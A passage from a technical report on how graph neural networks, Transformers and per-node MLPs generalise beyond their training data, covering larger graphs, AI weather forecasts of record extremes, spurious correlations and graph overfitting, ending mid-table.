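The sum is the share of a node's own value that remains after two rounds of averaging. On the road with four sensors, *D* is 2 at A and 3 at B and C, so the sum for B is 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.39. If B's readings rise far above the training range, the hybrid's forecast for B rises only 39% as fast as the MLP's. This damping is useful if the sensor is faulty, but not if there is a real jam. When the readings at all sensors rise together, as on a holiday, the averages rise by the same amount and there is no damping.

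A second theorem concerns how soon the output becomes linear. The bound on the remaining difference in slope is proportional to

$$\frac{1+(D_{\max}-1)\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}{t}$$

where *D*_max is the largest *D* among the node and its neighbours, and *α* is the lowest cosine similarity between any of these nodes and the average of its own neighbours. With *D*_max = 3 and *α* = 0.8, the bound is 2.2 times that of an MLP at the same distance. If every node is identical to its neighbours, *α* is 1 and the two bounds are equal.

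Yang and colleagues interpret the larger bound as allowing a smoother transition, which could make a GNN more accurate just outside the training range, but they acknowledge that it guarantees neither. A larger upper bound allows the GNN to approach the straight line more slowly but does not prove that it does, and a curve that stays nonlinear for longer may still be wrong. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem that the benefit comes from the architecture at test time. A simpler explanation for the experimental results is that linked papers often share a subject, so averaging their features removes some of the random variation between papers.

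### Larger graphs

A larger graph can require extrapolation even if every node's features are within the training range. Yehudai and colleagues proved the worst-case theorem at the beginning of this report, in which a GNN fits one collection of graphs perfectly and fails on another. Jegelka explains that the decisive factor is each node's computation tree, which consists of the node, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, with one level for each layer of the GNN. A GNN always gives the same output to nodes with identical trees, but a sufficiently flexible GNN can give any output to a tree that does not occur in the training data.

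Even a small increase in graph size can create new trees. On the road with sensors A, B, C and D, every sensor is either at an end of the road or next to one. Adding a fifth sensor, E, after D gives the middle sensor, C, two neighbours that each have two neighbours. No sensor on the four-sensor road has this tree, so it is absent from the training data of a two-layer GNN trained only on such roads. If all sensors have the same features, roads with more than five sensors contain no trees that are new to a two-layer GNN trained on five-sensor roads.

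Whether a large graph's trees resemble those in the training graphs therefore depends on how the graph grows. If every pair of nodes has a 10% chance of being linked, a node has about 5 neighbours in a graph of 50 nodes and about 100 in a graph of 1,000, so almost all the larger graph's trees are new. Jegelka says the necessary similarity breaks down in such random graphs and in networks where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The similarity holds better in road networks, because a junction in a city usually has about as many roads as one in a small town.

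The theorem applies to a finite set of possible graphs and node features. With real-valued sensor readings, nearly every tree is new in the strict sense, so the theorem cannot be used to predict when a traffic model will fail. A model can also fail on a larger graph whose trees are all familiar. If it adds up the states of all nodes and passes the sum to an MLP, going from 50 sensors to 1,000 makes the sum about 20 times larger, and the MLP has to extrapolate. Averaging the states avoids this but removes information about the size of the graph.

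Theorists often favour sum aggregation because GNNs that use it can, in principle, imitate GNNs that use means or maximums. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe point out in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* that this guarantee holds only up to a given graph size, and that larger graphs may require a different network. No training method can remove this limitation, because it concerns what the network can represent. A larger graph causes a different problem in a Transformer by diluting its attention weights.

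Spectral GNNs process a graph through the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from its edges. Jegelka describes theorems showing that, under certain conditions, these models generalise to larger graphs if the small and large graphs come from the same underlying space. For example, the graphs might be built from a coarse and a fine set of points on the same surface. Yehudai and colleagues propose ways to use information about the test graphs in training, if developers know what those graphs will look like.

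### Weather records

Record-breaking weather provides a large real-world test of extrapolation, because AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and a record falls outside the range of what has happened before at that place. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were GraphCast, a GNN, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi, both Transformers. Physics World reports that the data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

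HRES forecast the records better than the AI models, which underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang attributes this to the models' difficulty generalising beyond their training data from 1979 to 2017, as if they had an "implicit ceiling".

The theorems on extrapolation do not imply a ceiling, because a straight line can continue past any value in the training data. It is also unclear how often predicting a record requires extrapolation, because the study defined records separately for each location and month. A temperature that breaks the April record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain. The AI models use the same weights everywhere, so they may have been trained on similar temperatures many times.

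Another possible explanation is the training loss. Suppose the record for a city is 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature will be 41°C with a probability of 30% and 36°C otherwise. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 37.5°C. A model trained on squared error will therefore not forecast a record, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast a record that does not occur.

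*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on forecasts for 2022, replacing FuXi with Aurora, another Transformer. Zhongwei Zhang worked on both this study and the earlier one. For each kind of record, the table gives the percentage of actual records that the model missed and the percentage of its forecast records that were false alarms.

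| Model | Heat, missed / false | Cold, missed / false | Wind, missed / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES, physics-based | 47 / 65 | 49 / 46 | 62 / 62 |
| GraphCast, GNN | 70 / 50 | 70 / 37 | 91 / 68 |
| Pangu-Weather, Transformer | 82 / 50 | 94 / 43 | 96 / 76 |
| Aurora, Transformer | 73 / 29 | 65 / 22 | 90 / 36 |

HRES missed the fewest records of each kind, but it also forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. The AI models forecast only 0.37 to 0.60 times as many as occurred. The top-ranked model therefore depends on how false alarms are scored. When Biegert and colleagues scored forecasts only where a record had occurred, as the earlier study did, HRES was generally the best. This method favours models that forecast extremes too often, because it ignores false alarms.

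A second score also counted false alarms, and on it all three AI models beat HRES at longer forecast horizons. This score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size and favours models trained on squared error. When Biegert and colleagues separated out systematic over- and underprediction, the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after statistical recalibration of every model's forecasts, the AI models were potentially more accurate on records than the physics-based ones.

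A model that forecasts many possible outcomes avoids much of this difficulty because it does not have to reduce them to a single number. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting conditions. Depending on the forecast horizon, 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

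Much of the physics-based ensemble's disadvantage came from forecasts that spanned too narrow a range. A standard statistical correction reduced its share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as the AI models, but the AI models remained better on scores that also penalise false alarms. In predicting three days ahead whether a heat record would occur, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI forecasts are capped at past temperatures, although they cover only heat and a single year.

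None of these studies isolates the effect of architecture. Biegert and colleagues found that the GNN missed the fewest heat records among the AI models, while one of the Transformers missed the fewest cold and wind records. The two Transformers differed by 30 percentage points on cold records, with the GNN between them. The models also differ in their training data. Aurora, for example, was trained on weather from 2018 to 2020, after the period used to define the records.

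The proposed improvements mostly do not settle whether to use a GNN or a Transformer. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) lists adding simulated extremes to the training data, using training methods from the statistics of extreme values, and combining AI with physics-based models. Simulated extremes would widen the training range, so fewer forecasts would require extrapolation. Hybrid models would supply known physical relations directly, much as the transformed inputs did in the gravity experiment.

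## Spurious correlations and how many each architecture can find

A spurious correlation is a statistical link that helps prediction in the training data but fails when conditions change. A model that relies on one can fail under a shift even when every input stays within its training range. A model that takes input from more nodes can learn more of these correlations, which suggests that Transformers should be the most vulnerable of the three architectures and per-node MLPs the least. Results from trained models only partly support this argument.

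### Three sources

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if neither quantity causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both depend on the moon. A model can still safely use this correlation because it is stable, which matters more for prediction under distribution shift than whether it is causal.

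A link can fail to last for three reasons:

- **Chance.** In a small sample, unrelated quantities can rise and fall together by accident. Two sensors at opposite ends of a city may happen to have their worst jams on the same few days.
- **A common cause that changes.** Traffic near two university campuses rises and falls with the term dates, so either campus predicts the other until one of them adopts a new calendar.
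- **A real link that ends.** Crowds from the stadium at A cause jams at B until the city opens a bypass.

A chance correlation disappears in any new data, so an ordinary in-distribution test reveals it. The other two kinds hold throughout the training conditions, so a model that relies on them can pass that test and then fail when those conditions change.

The way people collect data can also create correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes these from correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between water birds and watery backgrounds. A model that bases its decision on either kind has learned a shortcut.

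### Missing combinations

Xu and colleagues connect spurious correlations to their theorem on extrapolation, which requires training data in every direction from the origin. If the training images show camels only in deserts, this condition fails, and the model may be wrong about camels on grass.

Suppose a linear model scores images by shape and background. Shape is 1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, background is 1 for desert and −1 for grass, and the correct score equals the shape value. If every camel in the training images stands in a desert and every cow on grass, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to the solution closest to zero, which is 0.5 for each weight. A camel on grass then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, halfway between the correct scores for a camel and a cow.

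A single image of a camel on grass would leave only one perfect fit, with a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background. A ReLU MLP would need more varied examples. A model can also learn a spurious correlation when such combinations are present but rare. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists imbalanced groups among the origins of spurious correlations, because a rule that fits the majority already scores well. If 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, a model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time.

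### Counting the candidate cues

A per-node MLP can learn spurious correlations only from a node's own record. A GNN can also learn them from the records of the node's neighbours, and a Transformer from those of every other node. In a network of 170 sensors with five neighbours each, one GNN layer can use 850 directed links between sensors, while a Transformer can use 28,730. *HTMformer* (2025) similarly argues that because most forecasting benchmarks are small, complex models that mix series tend to pick up chance correlations.

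The strength of chance correlations is easy to calculate. Suppose each sensor has one value for each of 50 independent days, such as how far traffic was above its usual level. For two unrelated Gaussian variables with *n* observations, the squared correlation follows a Beta(1/2, (*n* − 2)/2) distribution (*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models*, 2017). The table shows the median size of the strongest correlation between one sensor and a group of others when all the sensors are unrelated.

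| Independent days | 1 other sensor | 5 neighbours | 169 other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

If a model picks the strongest of the 169 cues and gives it a weight of 0.40, its squared error on the 50 days falls from 1 to 0.84. On new days the cue doesn't help prediction, and the error rises to about 1.16. With the strongest of five neighbours, the error is 0.95 on the 50 days and 1.05 on new days.

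Real sensors also correlate with one another, which the table ignores. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proves a limit that allows for this. If the target is Gaussian and independent of *p* other variables, its strongest correlation with any of them is unlikely to be much above

$$\sqrt{1-p^{-2/(n-2)}}$$

when *p* is large, however those variables relate to one another. For 50 days this gives 0.44 with 169 sensors and 0.25 with five. Sensors that move together offer fewer different chances of a coincidence, so the true figure for a road network is probably lower than the table suggests.

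Combinations of variables are more prone to spurious correlation than single variables. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated 60 observations of 800 unrelated variables, and also of 6,400. The strongest correlation between the first variable and any other was higher with 6,400 variables, and a combination of just four others could match the first variable very closely.

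These numbers apply only to chance links, which weaken with more data and fail even when conditions stay the same. They therefore explain ordinary overfitting better than the generalisation gap under shift. The other two sources have no such formula. Wider access still exposes a model to more links that might change, but also to more links that last.

### What trained models use

The count assumes that a model can learn each link separately. A mixing linear model can, because it has separate weights for each pair of series. An attention layer applies the same query, key and value matrices to every pair, so it can exploit a coincidence between two particular sensors only if their inputs distinguish them from the others. Learned sensor vectors make such coincidences easier to exploit, while penalties on large weights, such as the one in PRReg, make them harder to exploit.

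Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PRELUDE*, examined which links between series trained forecasting models use. They tested seven models that combine series by pooling, attention, graphs or estimated time delays. Without retraining, they replaced the weights that each target gives to the other series with one set shared by all targets. If a model relied on links between particular series, this should have removed most of the benefit of using the other series. All seven models kept most of that benefit. One graph model had chosen different sources for each target, yet it kept 94% of the benefit with a plain average.

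The reason is that all the series share a common component, such as the daily rush hours. Suppose each reading is the sum of a common part *c* and a deviation *u*ⱼ specific to sensor *j*. Because the weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to one, the weighted average is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(c+u_j)=c+\sum_j a_{ij}u_j$$

The part of the signal that all sensors share passes through in full whatever the weights are, while each sensor's deviation from it is scaled by that sensor's weight. Song and colleagues measured this in iTransformer, which applies attention across series, on the 170 sensors of PEMS08. Changing only a target's most informative source had less than a hundredth of the effect of making the same change at all sensors. In only 3.9% of cases, the largest weight fell on a source that the target depends on.

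These models therefore make little use of links between particular sensors, false or real, and the count of 28,730 greatly overstates what they learn. *SFi-Former* (2025) argues that irrelevant patterns can spread through a Transformer even at low attention weights. But spreading the weights also averages out unrelated patterns, because the average of 169 independent deviations is typically a thirteenth as large as one of them.

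Models that use mainly the common component can still fail under shift. The component reflects common causes, so forecasts based on it could fail at sensors that stop following the general pattern, a change Song and colleagues did not test. Some attention models also depend more on their exact weights, as those in the earlier traffic experiment did.

Links between particular series can improve forecasts when a model finds them. Song and colleagues built a model that first estimates the common component, then searches what remains for links. In traffic forecasts 15 minutes ahead, these links accounted for 19–42% of the model's improvement over one that used only each sensor's own past. In forecasts up to an hour ahead on PEMS08, they accounted for 3%.

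Wu, Sun and Lu (2026), in *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, found a much larger benefit from mixing on simulated physical systems and the PEMS traffic data. The per-series version of their model and earlier mixing models had 61–178% higher MSE on average than their mixing model. Excluding the other series to avoid false cues can therefore make forecasts much less accurate. The weak results of the earlier mixing models also suggest that access to the other series does not alone guarantee the benefit.

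### Time delays that change

*Rethinking Channel Dependence for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2024) studies lead-lag relations, in which changes in one series precede changes in another. These relations hold for a while and then change. One series may influence the other directly, or both may respond to the same cause at different times, as when a typhoon cools coastal cities a few days before inland ones. If traffic is recorded every five minutes and the drive from A to B takes 10 minutes, A leads B by two readings. If roadworks lengthen the drive to 25 minutes, A leads by five, and a model with fixed weights on the old delay uses the wrong readings from A.

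To find how far series *i* leads series *j*, Zhao and Shen compute the correlation at every possible delay *δ* over the last *L* readings:

$$R(\delta)=\frac1L\sum_{t}\frac{x^{(i)}_{t-\delta}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\cdot\frac{x^{(j)}_{t}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are each series' mean and standard deviation. The estimated lead is the delay with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. Zhao and Shen applied this method to 21 weather measurements taken every ten minutes in Germany. Some series that often led another in the training period no longer did so in the test period, and new leaders appeared. For one pair, a lead of about 42 hours was common in training but rare in the test, where leads of about 7 and 21 hours appeared instead.

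Part of this change may be estimation error. Each estimate is the highest of many correlations, so chance can change which one is highest even when the real relation stays the same. The common component adds to this error. On simulated series with known sources, Song and colleagues found that lagged correlations identified only a third of the sources in the raw data, but 96.7% after they removed the common component.

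Zhao and Shen's method, LIFT, re-estimates the leaders for each forecast. It takes a forecast from any existing model, shifts each leader by its estimated lead to align it with the target's future, and learns how much of each shifted series to blend into the forecast. Across six datasets, LIFT reduced error by an average of 7.9% for two per-series models and 3.0% for a Transformer and a GNN that mix series. It sometimes failed on datasets with only seven series, such as ETTh1, where it raised a linear model's MSE from 0.472 to 0.509 at the longest horizon.

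Zhao and Shen attribute the weakness of earlier mixing models to fixed weights, such as the GNN's single learned graph. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because they did not test a version of LIFT with fixed leaders. A later test by Song and colleagues casts some doubt on their explanation. When the common component was removed before estimating the leaders, LIFT chose the strongest source for 33–47% of the traffic sensors, up from 23–26%, but its error rose by 4.1–12.6%. LIFT's benefit on traffic may therefore have come largely from the common component.

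Some links between particular sensors also last. Song and colleagues' model selects 16 candidate sources for each sensor from the training period and keeps them. Replacing these with random candidates raised its MSE by 1.6–1.9% on two traffic datasets at 15 minutes ahead. But the test period began only weeks after training, so this is not evidence that the links would last a year.

### Hidden environments in node prediction

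*Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that GNNs classifying nodes cannot simply take a common cause into account when it is missing from the data. In the paper's example, a GNN predicts whether members of a university's social network like basketball. Having friends who love sports is a stable cue. Having young friends is also a cue at the university, where youth and basketball are both common, but may fail on a professional network such as LinkedIn.

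Their causal graph has three variables: the hidden environment *E*, the node's surroundings *G* (its own features and those of nearby nodes) and the label *Y*. Arrows lead from *E* to both *G* and *Y*, and from *G* to *Y*. Standard training learns P(*Y* | *G*), which mixes the effect of the surroundings with that of the environment. The method instead aims for the probability of *Y* if someone set *G* from outside, which removes the arrow from *E* to *G*:

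$$P(Y\mid do(G))=\sum_e P(Y\mid G,e)\,P(e)$$

Suppose half of the users are at a university, where 90% have young friends and 60% like basketball. Among the rest, 20% have young friends and 20% like basketball. Within each half, users with young friends are no more likely to like basketball than the others. In the combined data, however, 53% of users with young friends like basketball but only 24% of the others do, so a standard model learns to use friends' age as a cue. The formula removes this spurious correlation because it gives (60% + 20%)/2 = 40% whether or not a user's friends are young.

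This calculation needs to know each user's environment. Because that information is usually missing, the method infers a substitute. Each layer of the GNN has *K* sets of weights, and a small classifier decides how much each node uses of each set. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(E\mid G)}\big[\log p(Y\mid G,E)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(E\mid G)\,\|\,p_0(E)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions given the inferred environment. The second penalises the classifier's distribution *q* for departing from the uniform distribution *p*₀, so that the inferred environment depends less on the node's surroundings. This objective comes from a bound that holds for any inferred environments. It does not guarantee that they match the real ones or that the model ignores every false cue.

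Wu and colleagues tested the method with a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT). On three citation networks, they added features computed from each paper's correct label and a domain number, then changed the domains at test time. The other tests used later papers or social networks from other regions. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent, except for Twitch, where it gives a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

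| Test | GCN, standard | GCN, causal method | GAT, standard | GAT, causal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, planted features | 74.30 | 96.12 | 91.10 | 97.30 |
| Citeseer, planted features | 74.93 | 94.57 | 82.60 | 95.33 |
| PubMed, planted features | 81.36 | 88.82 | 84.80 | 89.89 |
| ogbn-arxiv, papers from 2014–2016 | 56.33 | 59.01 | 57.15 | 60.44 |
| ogbn-arxiv, papers from 2018–2020 | 45.83 | 56.27 | 46.22 | 59.61 |
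| Twitch, average of three other regions | 60.61 | 61.77 | 59.84 | 61.78 |

The planted tests are easier than they look because the test graphs contain the same papers as the training graphs, with the same original features and labels, so a model can also score well by remembering papers. The ogbn-arxiv results avoid this problem, and there the gain grew from about 3 points to 10–13 as the time gap between training and test papers widened. On Twitch, the gain was only 1–2 points. The method has several times as many weights as a standard GNN, but extra capacity does not explain the whole gain, because accuracy on new papers fell when Wu and colleagues removed the penalty.

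*SCL-GNN* (2026) adjusts a GNN's weights after training to reduce the influence of spurious features. However, its estimate of which features are spurious can overfit when few nodes are labelled.

### Planted cues in different architectures

When the planted features in Cora changed, the GCN lost 20.5 points of accuracy under standard training, while the GAT lost only 4.5. Both use information from the same neighbours, so the number of accessible cues cannot explain the difference. How a model weights its neighbours can affect its robustness as much as how many neighbours it has.

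A per-node MLP uses only the node's own features, so it cannot use the graph to compensate when those features contain a misleading cue. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) tested an MLP and three GNNs on synthetic data, and all had almost perfect accuracy at first. Shuffling the features between nodes reduced the MLP to chance, while the GNNs remained fairly accurate by using the graph. The data favoured the GNNs, because the graph stayed informative after the shuffle.

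Image models also differ in whether their access is local or global. Convolutional networks combine nearby pixels, much as a GNN combines neighbours, while vision Transformers apply attention to the whole image. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) compares them on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. With equal tuning, the best model of each kind reached about 52% accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. Newer models did better than older ones, but global attention neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. Deep convolutional networks can also cover most of an image, so the two kinds of model differed less in access than a per-node MLP and a Transformer do.

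*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removed parts of images one at a time to measure how much a model relied on irrelevant ones. This reliance differed substantially between vision Transformers that had the same architecture but were trained with different methods. A direct test of the candidate-cue argument would train an MLP, a GNN and a Transformer in the same way, and plant the same false cue first in a node's own features, then in a neighbour's and then in a distant node's. None of these experiments did this.

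## Using the graph when it should be ignored

A false cue can be in the graph itself as well as in the nodes' features. Graph overfitting occurs when a GNN uses the graph even though it would predict better by ignoring it. For example, a molecule's mass depends only on which atoms it contains. A GNN trained to predict the mass may still rely partly on the bonds, and then fail on molecules whose atoms are bonded differently from those in the training data.

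Some GNNs cannot ignore their graph. A GCN applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours, so it can't remove the neighbours' influence without also removing the node's own. Other GNNs have separate weights for the two:

$$h_i'=\sigma\Big(W_1h_i+W_2\sum_{j\in N(i)}h_j+b\Big)$$

Here *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of node *i*, *σ* is an activation such as ReLU, and *b* is a learned constant. If training sets *W*₂ to zero in every layer, the GNN processes each node separately, as a per-node MLP does.

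### The same network with and without edges

In *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested whether a graph neural network learns to ignore the graph when that is the best solution. They trained the same architecture twice, once on the graphs in the data and once on the same nodes with all edges removed. The network sums the final states of all nodes to predict one label for the whole graph.

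In the synthetic task, the edges contained no information about the label. Each graph had 20 nodes with 128 random features each, and every pair of nodes had a 50% chance of being linked. The label was the sign of a weighted sum of all the features. The GNN reached 94.5% accuracy with the edges and 97.5% without them. With the edges, the network could still have represented the better solution by setting *W*₂ to zero, so the difference comes from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can compute.

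Bechler-Speicher and colleagues kept the features and labels but changed the edges. The GNN's accuracy changed too, so it was not ignoring the edges. Accuracy was highest on regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours. On every kind of graph with edges, the GNN's weights for neighbours were larger overall than its weights for the node itself.

For real data, the table compares a model without edges to four GNNs trained on the original graphs. The figures are percentage accuracies, except for mol-hiv, where a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Despite its name, GraphTransformer applies attention only to a node's neighbours.

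| Dataset | No edges | GraphConv | GIN | GATv2 | GraphTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes, 600 proteins | 64.2 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| D&D, 1,178 proteins | 77.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| Proteins, 1,113 proteins | 74.1 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| NCI1, 4,110 compounds | 72.8 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| mol-hiv, 41,127 molecules | 69.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

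On Enzymes and D&D, using the edges made all four GNNs worse, by 3 to 7 percentage points. On NCI1 and mol-hiv, it improved all four by 4 to 11 points. The differences on Proteins were smaller than the variation between runs. Graph overfitting is therefore a risk on some datasets, but not a reason to avoid GNNs in general. Enzymes and D&D are also small, so their training data contain less evidence that the edges are unhelpful.

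A graph can also contain useful information that a GNN fails to use. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues count this as graph overfitting too, because the GNN would still do better without the edges. The results for Enzymes therefore don't prove that a protein's structure is irrelevant to its function.

### Random and complete graphs

Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, ran a similar test on 13 datasets. They removed all edges, replaced them with random ones, or linked every pair of nodes. They tuned three GNNs separately on each version of each dataset and compared 100 runs of the best one. The table ranks the versions by accuracy on four datasets, with ties where the difference was not statistically significant.

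| Dataset | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | no edges | original and complete, tied | – | random |
| D&D | random | complete | original and no edges, tied | – |
| NCI1 | original | complete | random | no edges |
| mol-hiv | original | complete and random, tied | – | no edges |

These results confirm graph overfitting on Enzymes and the benefit of the real edges on NCI1 and mol-hiv. On D&D, removing the edges no longer helped, but random edges worked better than the real ones. Different inputs may explain part of the disagreement, since Bechler-Speicher and colleagues list 89 features for each node in D&D, while Coupette and colleagues say the original dataset has none.

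The original graph had significantly higher accuracy than all three replacements on only four of the 13 datasets. On NCI1 and mol-hiv, even random edges were better than none, so some of the benefit of message passing on these datasets does not depend on which atoms are bonded, as with road links in the traffic forecasts. Someone who compared the original graph only with an empty one would mistakenly attribute this benefit to the chemistry.

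A GNN can also perform about as well without its edges. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) examined GNNs that receive a graph of background knowledge. Removing every edge barely changed their performance, and the one exception, a GCN, lost only 1.4%.

### Why small weights favour the neighbours

The explanation offered by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues is the implicit bias of gradient descent towards small weights. They analyse a linear GNN with one layer, which gives a graph the score

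$$f=w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i+w_2\cdot\sum_i d_i\,x_i$$

where *xᵢ* contains the features of node *i* and *dᵢ* is its number of neighbours. The second sum contains *dᵢ* because each node sends its features to *dᵢ* neighbours, so they enter the total *dᵢ* times. The sign of *f* is the predicted label.

If such a model can classify all the training graphs correctly, an earlier theorem implies that gradient descent approaches, up to a common scale, the solution of

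$$\min_{w_1,w_2}\ \lVert w_1\rVert^2+\lVert w_2\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y\,f\ge 1\ \text{for every training graph}$$

where *y* is the correct label, 1 or −1. Among all the weights that separate the two classes by a given margin, training therefore tends towards the smallest.

Suppose every node in the training graphs has *r* neighbours. The two sums are then proportional, and the score becomes (*w*₁ + *rw*₂)·Σ*xᵢ*. Only the combination *w*₁ + *rw*₂ affects the fit, so the training data cannot determine how to divide the weight between the two paths. A unit of weight on the neighbour path changes the score *r* times as much as a unit on the node's own path, so the neighbour path needs less weight to reach a given score.

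For example, suppose there is a single feature, *r* = 5, and *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ must equal 1. Ignoring the graph requires *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, with a squared size of 1. The smallest solution is *w*₁ = 1/26 and *w*₂ = 5/26, with a squared size of 1/26. Both solutions give the same scores on every training graph, but in the second, 25/26 of the score (about 96%) comes through the neighbours.

In general, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a linear GNN that fits regular training graphs perfectly ends with

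$$w_2=r\,w_1$$

The more neighbours each node has, the more the model relies on them, even though the correct answer does not depend on them. In experiments with one and two linear layers, the ratio of the weights did converge to *r*.

### A star that reverses the answer

The way the weights are divided has an effect only when the graph changes. For example, a GNN trained on graphs where every node has five neighbours has weights *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 5, after rescaling. The correct label is the sign of the sum of all node values. The test graph is a star, with a hub linked to 19 leaves that have no other links. The hub has the value −1 and each leaf 0.5.

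The true sum is −1 + 19 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the correct label is positive. The GNN multiplies each value by 1 + 5*dᵢ*, which is 96 for the hub and 6 for a leaf:

$$f=96\times(-1)+19\times 6\times 0.5=-96+57=-39$$

The hub counts 16 times as much as a leaf, and the GNN gives the wrong label. This is a covariate shift in the graph alone, because the node values are not unusual and the rule that determines the label has not changed.

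If the same 20 values were on a ring, where every node has two neighbours, each would count 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 times, and the score would be 11 × 8.5 = 93.5. If every pair of nodes were linked, the score would be 96 × 8.5 = 816. If every node in a graph has the same number of neighbours, *r*′, the score is the true sum times 1 + 5*r*′, which is positive, so the sign is always right.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of both results for labels that depend only on the sum of the node features. They first show (Theorem 3.2) that a linear GNN trained on unlimited data from one distribution of graphs can have an error rate of at least 25% on another, even when node features are drawn the same way in both. The proof uses regular graphs for training and stars for testing. As a star grows, its hub comes to determine the GNN's answer but contributes almost nothing to the true sum,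 so the answers approach random guesses.

The second theorem (Theorem 3.3) states that a GNN trained on unlimited data from graphs where every node has *r* neighbours makes no errors on graphs where every node has *r*′ neighbours, if the node features come from the same distribution. A GNN trained on regular graphs therefore uses neighbours heavily, but this does no harm as long as the test graphs are also regular.

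Unlimited data do not prevent the failure on stars because regular graphs never separate the two sums. Training graphs with uneven degrees would separate them. If some nodes have more neighbours than others, a linear GNN with a non-zero *w*₂ gives those nodes the wrong weight, and some combination of node values will make its output wrong. With enough such examples, only *w*₂ = 0 fits them all. The random graphs in the synthetic task had uneven degrees, so the GNN's lower accuracy there reflects limited data, and more examples should in principle have closed the gap.

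Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also trained a linear GNN on 20-node graphs with five neighbours per node and tested it on other kinds of graph:

| Test graphs | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Regular, 10 or 15 neighbours per node | 100 |
| Random, 20%, 50% or 80% of pairs linked | 100 |
| Preferential attachment, 3 links per new node | 98.0 |
| Preferential attachment, 15 links per new node | 93.2 |
| Stars | 75.9 |

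Preferential attachment produces hubs because new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones. Accuracy fell most on the stars, as the theory predicts, but it was higher than the exact weight ratio would suggest. With features drawn from a standard normal distribution, as in the synthetic task, weights in the ratio 5 to 1 give the right sign on only about 66% of 20-node stars and 87% of random graphs with 20% of pairs linked. The trained weights or the test features must therefore have differed from these assumptions.

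Theorem 3.4 covers nearly regular graphs. It splits the GNN's score into the part that an *r*′-regular graph would produce and a remainder due to uneven degrees. If the remainder is no larger in magnitude than the regular part for some *r*′, the label is correct. In the star example with *r*′ = 2, the regular part is 93.5 and the remainder is −132.5, so the condition fails.

These theorems all concern one-layer linear models. The proof of the weight ratio extends to several linear layers, but none of the results covers networks with ReLU or attention. The evidence for those networks is experimental. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues repeated the synthetic task with GIN, a graph attention network and GraphTransformer, and found that the choice of irrelevant edges affected the accuracy of all three.

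### Graph attention networks

Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, show that trained graph attention networks (GATs) rarely ignore useless neighbours, even though a GAT can in principle give a node's own state nearly all the weight. In one test, they gave the papers in Cora random labels and made each paper's label its only input feature. A model only had to copy its input, and the neighbours were pure noise. The table shows test accuracy in per cent at the point in training where the loss was lowest.

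| Layers | GAT | GATE |
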